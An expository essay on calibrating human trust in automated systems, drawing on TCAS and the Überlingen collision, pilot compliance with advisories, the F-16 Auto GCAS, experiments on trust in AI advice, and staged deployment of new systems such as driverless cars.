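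TCAS first chooses between up and down. It calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would each put the aircraft at the moment of closest approach, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then chooses how strong a manoeuvre to order. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the direction is down and the options are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute or descend at 2,500. TCAS picks the gentlest option that leaves enough room, in this case 400 feet.

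These calculations assume that the pilot will begin to respond after five seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and only one receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. It will be about 460 feet higher when they pass if its pilot responds after five seconds, but only about 335 feet higher if the pilot takes ten, which is less than the 400 feet in the example.

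When both aircraft carry TCAS, their units also have to avoid choosing the same direction. Every aircraft's transponder has a unique numerical address, and the unit on the aircraft with the lower address chooses first. It sends the other unit a message meaning "do not climb" or "do not descend", and the second unit chooses among the remaining manoeuvres. If the first aircraft will descend, the second must not, so it may receive an order to climb.

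This coordination means that a pilot needs a stronger reason to override an advisory. A pilot who thinks descending would be safer has to consider that the other crew may already have an order to descend. In that case, a manoeuvre that would be sensible if the other aircraft were flying level can be the worst one available. The controller may not know about the advisories until a pilot reports one.

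Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft had it, and about 62 if both had it and both crews responded. Unlike the benefit of following a program that reads scans, the benefit one crew gets from following TCAS depends on whether the other aircraft has it and its crew responds.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner carrying many Russian schoolchildren to Spain were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the equipment that would have warned him. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the planes collided.

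Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the order to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction more urgently. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided just below 35,000 feet. All 71 people aboard died.

Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed it.

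| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level, as the controller intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Pass safely | Probably pass safely |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collide | Probably pass safely |

There is little evidence that the crew distrusted TCAS. The captain may have done what he thought the rules required. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid.

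The risk of conflicting instructions from controllers and TCAS was already known. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller mixed them up and told one to descend while TCAS was instructing it to climb. It descended, and so did the other jet, which was following TCAS. They missed each other by a little over 100 metres, and the last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

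In 2003 ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, changed its procedures to make clear that a TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. The main justification is that each crew will know what the other is going to do. Even if controllers had been slightly more accurate than TCAS on average, letting crews follow whichever seemed better at the time could still have led to another collision like the one at Überlingen.

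The rule still allows a few exceptions. Warnings of a stall or of approaching ground, for instance, take priority over TCAS, because obeying an order to descend could fly an aircraft into a mountain. Pilots can recognise these exceptions in a second because manufacturers have given each its own alarm.

Engineers also changed TCAS. Its straight-line projections had depended on both crews complying, and Katz and colleagues consider the system's poor handling of unexpected behaviour one of the factors in the collision. Version 7.1, which Europe made compulsory in 2015, is better at detecting when two aircraft are still converging because one crew has ignored its advisory. It can then reverse the order to the crew that is complying.

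### How often pilots follow advisories

A rule that gives TCAS priority works only if pilots obey it. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, measured how often pilots do. They used a year of radar recordings from busy airspace in western and central Europe, covering over nine million flight hours and including 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

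Researchers checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory against published industry guidance. By this strict standard, pilots had followed only 38% of the advisories that could be assessed. They had responded too weakly to 24% and were flying the opposite way in 34%.

About nine in ten of the "opposite" cases in the last figure involved orders to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, about the average in the study, when the order arrives. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers of TCAS assumed will wait five seconds and then reduce the climb rate for three. When the eight seconds are up, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute, which can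 count as flying the opposite way under the strict standard.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows the pilot five seconds to react and gives credit for changing vertical speed as fast as could be expected of the aircraft.

| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | 38% | 55% |
| **Too weak** | 24% | 31% |
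| **No response** | Not counted separately | 9% |
| **Opposite** | 34% | 1% |
| **Excessive** | 5% | 4% |

The second method seems fairer, since it doesn't fault pilots for failing to do what the aircraft could not have done in time. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that the strict method overcounts opposite responses, though they want data recorded on board aircraft to confirm it. But even by the second method, pilots did not fly 45% of advisories as ordered. Most of those responses were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle.

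Pilots followed orders to climb or descend least often, though a slow response matters most for these orders. Under the fairer method, pilots followed 30% of climb orders and 34% of descend orders, compared with well over half of the orders to level off. Of the 22 aircraft that were flying level when told to climb, 15 had not responded after eight seconds. Some of those pilots may have been about to respond, but among pilots who hadn't responded to a climb order after eight seconds and whose advisory was still active, most still hadn't responded after twelve.

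Airline pilots followed 59% of advisories, compared with 40% for business jet pilots. By the strict method, pilots followed only 14% of climb orders above 29,000 feet, where the other aircraft is usually harder to see in time. The radar data therefore don't support the common belief in aviation that pilots disregard advisories mostly at low altitude, where they are more likely to see the other aircraft.

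In 38 close encounters, aircraft whose pilots fully followed an order to climb or descend passed an average of about 450 feet above or below the other aircraft. The average was about 310 feet when pilots responded too weakly and 225 feet when they flew the opposite way. The sample is small, and pilots fully complied in only five cases, so these averages are consistent with the simulations but add little evidence.

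### Why these figures don't prove distrust

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the pilots' reasons, and several, such as surprise, have nothing to do with distrust. The recordings contain roughly one first advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might receive one every nine years. A pilot who hears an alarm so rarely can easily take more than five seconds to act on it, however much he trusts it.

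Pilots may also be reluctant to jolt passengers. Some seem to treat the order to level off as a nuisance alert and delay until they reach their assigned altitude, where they were going to stop anyway. They may be right that their own aircraft was never going to climb further, but they can't be sure that the other crew will hold their altitude or that they have set their own correctly, and TCAS exists to guard against such mistakes.

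Michalski and Drozdowski mention a 2017 survey in which a significant number of pilots admitted that advisories often go unfollowed. Pilots' reports would probably still put non-compliance lower than radar does, because a pilot who levelled off four seconds late is likely to remember obeying. Radar data are better for measuring what the aircraft did, and interviews soon after each event would be better for finding out why. A regulator needs both because the remedy depends on the cause. Pilots who are surprised by an advisory need practice, while those who think most advisories are needless may need a system that issues fewer of them.

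### What non-compliance costs

The simulation results make it possible to estimate roughly how much protection is lost when pilots don't comply. Suppose two aircraft on a collision course both have TCAS, and each crew complies with probability *p*. Then:

risk ratio = *p*² ÷ 62 + 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 8 + (1 − *p*)²

The first term covers encounters where both crews comply, the second covers those where only one does, and the third covers those where neither does and TCAS gives no protection. A risk ratio of 1 would mean that TCAS made no difference.

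| Share of crews that comply | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| **38%** (followed, strict method) | 0.45 |
| **55%** (followed, allowing for reaction time) | 0.27 |
| **86%** (the same, counting weak responses) | 0.06 |
| **90%** | 0.05 |
| **100%** | 0.02 |

Raising compliance from 38% to 90% would cut the remaining risk by about nine-tenths, with no change to the equipment. About 78% of crews would have to comply to reach the tenfold reduction in near-collisions that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated.

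The calculation makes three simplifications. It treats the crews as independent, although two crews surprised at the same moment in the same busy airspace may both be slow. It assumes that both aircraft receive an advisory, but in 84% of the encounters on radar only one did. It also gives a weak response either no credit or full credit, although the right amount must lie between. That scoring choice alone changes the result from 0.27 to 0.06.

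The formula also counts a crew that flies the wrong way as if it had no TCAS. This can understate the risk, as at Überlingen, where the Boeing's correct response took it down towards an aircraft that was also descending. The compliance rates mostly describe orders to level off, which may be less urgent than orders given in encounters that would end in a collision. Using the rate for climb and descend orders, about 31%, would put the risk ratio slightly above 0.5.

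Low compliance with TCAS does not make flying in an airliner dangerous. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. The rate is this low because controllers and flight planning keep nearly all aircraft apart before TCAS is needed. Low compliance weakens the last layer of protection, so it matters only when the others have failed.

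### Fewer alerts and automatic responses

Engineers can also reduce the number of disagreements by reducing nuisance alerts. Air traffic has grown since the designers of TCAS set its rules, and the system now issues many such alerts, especially near busy airports where pilots are keeping apart by sight. Fixing this is hard because TCAS consists of many if-then rules, and changing one can affect the others in ways that are difficult to predict.

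Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a large table of costs. Its designers assign a very high cost to a collision and a much lower one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision to find the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation. The calculation allows for the chance that the other aircraft will climb or descend and that the pilot will respond late, whereas TCAS assumes a fixed delay of five seconds.

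An invented example shows how this removes needless alerts. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 1. If the risk of collision is 1 in 2,000 and an advisory would cut it to 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty is 0.5 points without the advisory and 1.05 with it, so the system waits. If the aircraft keep converging and the risk rises to 1 in 100, which an advisory would cut to 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is 10 points without the advisory and 2 with it, so the system issues the alert.

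Someone still has to choose the costs, and Katz and colleagues report that tuning them took 15 months, as engineers looked for a balance between safety and disruption that regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations could accept. Test crews flew 279 staged encounters, and ACAS X then spent nine months on ordinary flights across the United States. The designers used years of recorded TCAS advisories to find which situations caused needless alerts, and greatly reduced the number of these alerts. ACAS X gives airline pilots the same kinds of orders as TCAS and coordinates with it in the same way, so airlines can replace TCAS gradually.

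Fewer nuisance alerts should give pilots less reason to ignore the rest, but they won't help a pilot who freezes. Airbus has dealt with that problem by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. The function, first certified on the A380 in 2009 and later offered on other models, makes the climb or descent if the autopilot is on. If the pilot is flying by hand, it shows on the main display how far to raise or lower the nose. Another Airbus function slows the climb or descent as an aircraft nears its assigned altitude with traffic nearby, which prevents many orders to level off.

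In an ordinary cockpit, a startled crew that does nothing has in effect overridden TCAS. An Airbus with this function switched on follows TCAS if the crew does nothing, though the pilot can still override it by disconnecting the autopilot.

Automatic response helps even if only one of the two aircraft has it. Under the formula's assumptions, the risk ratio is about 0.07 if one aircraft always complies and the other's crew complies 55% of the time, compared with 0.27 when people fly both. But the autopilot will also follow a bad advisory, such as one based on a wrong altitude from the other aircraft's transponder. A pilot in cloud could not spot that error, so removing the human check there makes little difference. On a clear day near an airport, a pilot might notice in time, but would have to disconnect the autopilot within seconds.

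## Bringing users' trust into line with performance

An Airbus flies a TCAS advisory by itself only if the autopilot is on. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters will take the controls even from a pilot who is flying by hand. It pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control. Pilots can switch it off, so it helps only those who trust it enough to leave it on. They could also trust it too much and start taking risks they used to avoid.

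Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up, concentrate on a target, or black out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software locates the jet on the map and keeps predicting the path the jet would follow if it pulled up now. When that path is about to touch the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal.

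### Why preventing the crash came last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not impede.** It must stay out of the way while the pilot flies low, attacks targets on the ground, dogfights or flies in close formation.
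3. **Avoid collisions.** It must steer the jet away from the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it ranks last because a system that put it first would pull up early whenever the jet came near the ground. F-16 pilots often fly near the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary climb could spoil an attack or send the jet into another one flying beside it.

Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had carried six earlier systems that warned pilots about the ground. The warnings often sounded too early, and annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off. No warning could help a pilot who was unconscious. The accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed.

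A less protective system can save more people if pilots leave it on more of the time. Suppose one system prevents 99.9% of ground crashes when it is on, but pilots switch it off for 30% of their dangerous flying. It will prevent about 70% of crashes overall. If another system prevents only 98% when it is on, but pilots leave it on for 99% of their dangerous flying, it will prevent about 97%.

### The nuisance budget

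To avoid annoying pilots, the engineers had to find out how late a pull-up must come before a pilot stops thinking it unnecessary. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how they did it:

1. Test pilots flew towards the ground in a range of conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort.
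2. They rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.
3. Engineers compared these moments with the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just miss the ground.
4. They found that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up that began no more than 1.5 seconds before that last moment.

The engineers called this 1.5-second window the nuisance budget. If the system acts within it, the pilot has no reason to complain, because a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up. Ordinary pilots are less skilled than test pilots and would probably pull up earlier, so the limit should suit them too.

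Earlier systems used height above the ground instead of time. A jet at 1,000 feet has plenty of time to recover from a gentle descent but may have too little to recover from a steep, fast dive.

The system can't wait until the end of the window, because its map, its sensors and its prediction of the jet's path all contain small errors. Burns said the designers set it to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, though Koltai, Ho and colleagues give the trigger as 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. A jet losing 500 feet every second would drop between 125 and 400 feet in the time Burns gave, and 750 feet in 1.5 seconds.

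The budget is also why the designers gave up on warnings. An attentive pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning must come at least half a second earlier than pilots will tolerate. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no ground warning for these jets can be free of nuisance alerts. The designers had to remove the pilot's reaction time for the system to work without acting earlier than pilots would accept.

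### Thirty years of resistance

Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, but the Air Force didn't start installing it in its F-16s until 2014. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) blames distrust for the delay, saying the system met fierce resistance from pilots. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of the kind the system is designed to prevent, which killed 24 people, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012).

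Distrust was probably only part of the reason. The first version worked only in a limited range of flight conditions and used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground and can't detect a mountain ahead. Pilots who rejected that version may have judged it correctly. A version that worked in all flight conditions did not fly until 1998, and by then pilots' complaints about needless pull-ups had led to the nuisance tests.

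Money and attitudes held the project back too. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that combat equipment often gets funding before safety equipment, and that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s because of data about disoriented pilots. When Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot, reviewed the data in 2003, he found that they included accident numbers but not the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding the hours, he showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical faults.

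### What changed pilots' minds

Researchers studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS before and after the Air Force introduced it. They began with 15 experimental test pilots, who filled in an online survey and then gave interviews. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that these pilots trusted the system mainly because it did not pull up needlessly. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because its recovery, a roll and 5 g pull-up, was the one they had learned in training.

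Other influences on pilots' trust had less to do with performance. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they trusted the system before flying it because they respected the engineers, and that they would more readily trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. The engineers' competence is some evidence that the system works. A fellow pilot may be better at explaining what the system will do in a dogfight, but the presenter's job is not evidence that it works.

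Eleven of the test pilots plotted their trust in the system against its capability, marking one point for when they first encountered it and another for after they had gained experience. Most started with too little trust and ended slightly below the line where trust matches capability. Because the pilots estimated both trust and capability themselves, the graph shows only that they believed their trust was well calibrated. Many had also helped to develop the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more favourable to it.

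Pilots in ordinary squadrons provided a better test. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. How useful they thought the system was correlated strongly with how much they used it, while how easy they found it to use correlated only moderately with how useful they thought it was. Only about 12% had ever felt the system take over, so most must have formed their opinion from training, briefings and other pilots' stories. A single survey can't show whether finding the system useful leads pilots to use it or the other way round.

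In interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*) also found that pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately, helped by news that it had saved lives. The researchers were surprised that a pilot's reputation didn't suffer when the system had to step in. This matters because a pilot who feared for his reputation would have a reason to turn the system off.

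The pilots in the field study tended to blame faults on the hardware, so they kept trusting the system itself. That makes sense if a mechanic can replace the faulty part. But pilots depend on the sensors and the software together, so if the sensors fail often, pilots should rely on the system less, even if the software is not at fault.

Several of the test pilots still said that they didn't need Auto GCAS themselves, though it would be good for their colleagues. Fighter pilots need great confidence in combat, but the system exists for moments when a good pilot is unconscious or disoriented. Rumours also damaged trust. Koltai and colleagues heard that the system had failed in a crash, although the crashed aircraft did not have it.

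### A count of saves

By the autumn of 2010, test crews had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate in similar conditions is probably below 0.18%, or about 1 in 560. The designers also aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this kind, but that target doesn't measure how the system has performed in service.

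Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, since late 2014. The count is undated but must be later than July 2020, because the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots up to that month. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s and repeated the figures of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots as minimums, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

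To count a save, someone has to decide what would have happened without the system. This is easy in some cases, such as one Shapiro describes in which a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles above the ground to below 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the jet recovered. Even then, his instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording. The first pilot the system was credited with saving was conscious and also pulled up, at 7 g, so counting his case as a save depends more on judging whether he would have been too late by himself.

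The number of pilots saved may also overstate the number of lives saved. The 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 killed 24 people, so 12 similar crashes would have killed about 8 or 9. But unconscious pilots can't eject, and they may make up a larger share of the saves than of the earlier crashes.

The larger problem is that a count of saves leaves out the crashes. Imagine a fleet that used to have 12 ground crashes per million flight hours and now records 12 saves over the same distance in time. The saves are consistent with very different results:

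| What pilots do | Dangerous situations | Saves | Crashes | Change from 12 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fly as before** | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100% fewer |
| **Take more risks** | 20 | 12 | 8 | 33% fewer |
| **Take far more risks** | 24 | 12 | 12 | None |

Comparing accident rates per flight hour before and after the system arrived would show which row is closest to the truth, but neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force Research Laboratory gives such a rate with its count of saves. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the laboratory, has said that Auto GCAS "essentially solved" ground collisions for the later F-16 models that carried it first. His claim is more informative than the number of saves because it is about crashes, but it comes without a figure. The statistic that ground crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths was already in use around 2015, so it seems to describe the years before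 the system could have had much effect.

The older data allow a rough check on the Air Force's count of Auto GCAS saves. At the 1992 to 2004 rate, F-16s would have had about 15 ground crashes between September 2014 and July 2020. The Air Force counted 10 saves in that time, with the system on only part of the fleet. The numbers are close enough to suggest that these were real near-crashes and not harmless activations. The check can't show how much the crash rate fell, and it ignores changes in fleet size and flying hours.

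A proper comparison must also account for which jets had Auto GCAS. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan became disoriented at night, failed to recover and flew into the ground (U.S. Air Force, 2021). That death counts against Auto GCAS only if the system was on board and switched on. The rumours among test pilots were wrong on this point.

The US Navy may soon be able to provide better evidence. It plans to start fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade publication Aviation Week. If some squadrons get it a year or two before others, the Navy could compare their crash rates over the same period and on similar missions. Ground crashes are rare, so the comparison might need several years of data, and it would be more reliable if the Navy chose at random which squadrons went first.

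### When trust changes how pilots fly

The designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower because of it. A pilot who believes the system will always save him might use it as a combat tool, diving closer to the ground than he would otherwise dare. Tucker Hamilton, who directed testing of the F-35 fighter, warned in an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory that pilots must not use the system "as a crutch".

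The Air Force may have encouraged this. To get funding, supporters of Auto GCAS presented it to pilots and decision-makers as a way to improve combat performance as well as safety. A pilot who is told that it will make him a better fighter could reasonably conclude that he is meant to fly differently with it.

Test pilots also disagreed about a display that makes the system more transparent. Two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other in the pilot's view and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. They let a pilot see when the pull-up is about to begin and pull up first, and they also show how much closer to the ground he could go. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the display might change how pilots in ordinary squadrons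 fly.

Bolder flying would probably not cancel the whole benefit. If the system prevents 98% of ground crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to crash as often as they did without it. But the 98% figure comes from accidents in which pilots weren't counting on a rescue. A pilot who deliberately dives lower could meet dangers that the system doesn't cover, such as a new radio mast missing from its map, and would have less time to notice that the system had failed.

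Flying lower isn't always misuse. In combat it can hide a jet from radar, and the Air Force could decide that this is worth some extra risk. The pilot would be misusing the system only if he relied on it for more than it can do. Koltai and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some pilots fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, and researchers record how low they go. Researchers could study the same question on real missions by using flight recorders to compare how low pilots flew before and after they got the system.

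### Raising trust and correcting it

Users of other systems may also need more trust, less trust, or a better sense of when to trust. To find out which of these a method produces, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. In this invented example, a program gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Anyone who rejects its advice picks the other answer.

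| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Reassurance that the program is good** | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| **A flag on doubtful advice** | 68 | 4 | 84 |

Reassuring users improves their results, because the program is better than they are, but it also leads them to follow nearly all of its mistakes. If an update then left the program right in only 40 cases, and people kept following right and wrong advice as often as before, the reassured users would get 44 decisions right, compared with 60 for people who had no help.

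**Overall accuracy.** In experiments published in 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested how telling people a model's accuracy affects their trust in it. Participants guessed, with a model's help, whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated accuracy. People can use a truthful accuracy figure to correct their general opinion of a model, but not to work out which of its answers are wrong.

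A decision system can show users a confidence level with each answer. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 flight instructors flew simulated approaches with a program that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence level change as conditions changed. The instructors who saw the confidence level had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to change their response when it wasn't working.

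Better-calibrated trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people used a model to help predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they saw the model's confidence scores, they followed its high-confidence predictions more often, but their final decisions were no more accurate. A low confidence score helps only if the person, or someone they can ask, has relevant information that the model lacks. The scores also have to be accurate, because a model that often gives wrong answers with high confidence will lead people to trust it when it is wrong.

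Explaining an answer can make it more persuasive without helping people spot mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with AI and explanations than with no AI, but found no added benefit over seeing the AI's answer alone. An explanation is more likely to help when people can check it, as when a program points to a line in a contract.

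Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before following an AI's advice. In their 2021 experiment with 199 people, some had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who were simply shown the advice with an explanation. However, participants least liked the designs that helped most. A company that chooses the design users prefer might therefore choose one that makes them rely on the AI too much.

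People may check a machine more carefully after they have seen it go wrong. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Half experienced some of the program's failures during training, and the other half were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. Dietvorst's experiments, in which seeing a model's errors put people off a better forecaster, differed in that participants had to accept or reject the model altogether. People who can check each diagnosis can still use the program's good advice.

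Failures do less harm to trust when people know about them in advance. In driving-simulator experiments by Kraus et al., malfunctions reduced trust in an automated car only temporarily, and in one experiment people who had received fuller information about the system beforehand did not lose trust even temporarily. Calibrated trust should work this way, since people learn little from a failure they already expected.

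**Feedback on misplaced trust.** Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) built a system that detects signs of misplaced trust and alerts the user. In an online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes and chose whether to inspect each stretch of road themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone became less reliable in some weather. When people kept relying on it in conditions where they would do better themselves, a simple signal prompted them to reconsider, and their choices improved. The method requires good estimates of how well the machine and the person will each do, which are easier to get in a simulated drone task than in a hospital.

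Letting people adjust a system's output can increase their reliance on it without telling them anything new about its performance. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2018, people predicted students' scores on a mathematics test, and knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, and about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, about 70% chose the model whether the limit on adjustments was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with just under half when they could change nothing.

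People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used it and the limits on adjustment kept them from making its forecasts much worse. A company whose staff ignore a good forecasting program could try the same thing at almost no cost. But an adjustment of 2 percentiles can't correct a bad forecast, and people would probably be more willing to use a poor model too if they could adjust it. The company should therefore compare the program's forecasts with those of its staff before trying to make the program more popular.

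## Starting without a record and cutting back after a failure

A company can compare a forecasting program with its staff only after the program has made some forecasts. A new system has no such record. Decision-makers can either refuse to use it until someone proves that it performs well, or use it in a limited way to get that proof.

If everyone refused to use a system until there was proof from real use, nobody would ever collect that proof. Tests before release can only partly replace it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) notes that even thorough and costly checks before operation may be wrong, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as an example.

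Limited use can be worthwhile even if the new system is expected to make more errors. Suppose a tax office's clerks make errors on 4% of forms, and a new program is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 9%. Its expected rate is 5%, so a trial on 1,000 forms should produce about 10 more errors than the clerks would make. But the office will almost certainly learn from the trial which rate is correct, because the program would make about 10 errors at 1% and about 90 at 9%. If the rate is 1%, using the program for another 99,000 forms avoids about 2,970 errors. There is an even chance of that, so on average the trial adds about 10 errors and lets the office avoid about 1,485 later.

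The calculation holds because the errors are small and the office can stop using the system. Refusing to use a system is the better default when one failure could do more harm than years of good performance would prevent, as with the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor.

### Collecting evidence at low risk

The tax office could avoid even the 10 extra errors by having the clerks continue to decide every form while the program only records what it would have decided.

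A background trial reveals less about a system whose actions change what happens next. If a driver brakes and no crash follows, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed otherwise. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that analysts then have to reconstruct the missing outcome with a model, which may be wrong.

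The log also needs enough detail to distinguish types of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a safety monitor makes 4 errors in 50,000 decisions, 2 false alarms and 2 misses. A log that recorded only "4 errors" would fit 4 misses just as well. Salako and Muhammad found that even analysts who try to use such incomplete data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

After a background trial, the system can start to act on a small scale. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes keeping the risk acceptable at each stage while safe operation builds the case for a larger stage. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how this could work. If a fleet has driven 1 million miles without injuring anyone, the upper limit on its injury rate is about 3 per million miles, so another 100,000 miles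 should cause at most 0.3 injuries on average. After 10 million miles without an injury, the fleet could drive another 1 million miles with the same limit of 0.3 expected injuries.

The first stage has no performance record, so reliance has to be based on design checks and, where possible, a person ready to take over. Expanding use in stages also works only if failures show up before the next stage begins, and a program that approves bad mortgages could look successful for years.

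A company can also limit the system to conditions where failures do less harm, such as slow streets in dry weather. The record will then cover only those conditions.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would cost lives. Their *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes two of the 500 futures they modelled.

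| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of release** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safety at release** | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| **Years until the cars drive 80% of US miles** | 40 | 30 |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035, because they learn from the miles they drive. The full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found no scenario in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run, and some in which it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

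The 500 futures all come from one model, so they are not 500 separate pieces of evidence. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast automated vehicles will spread or improve.

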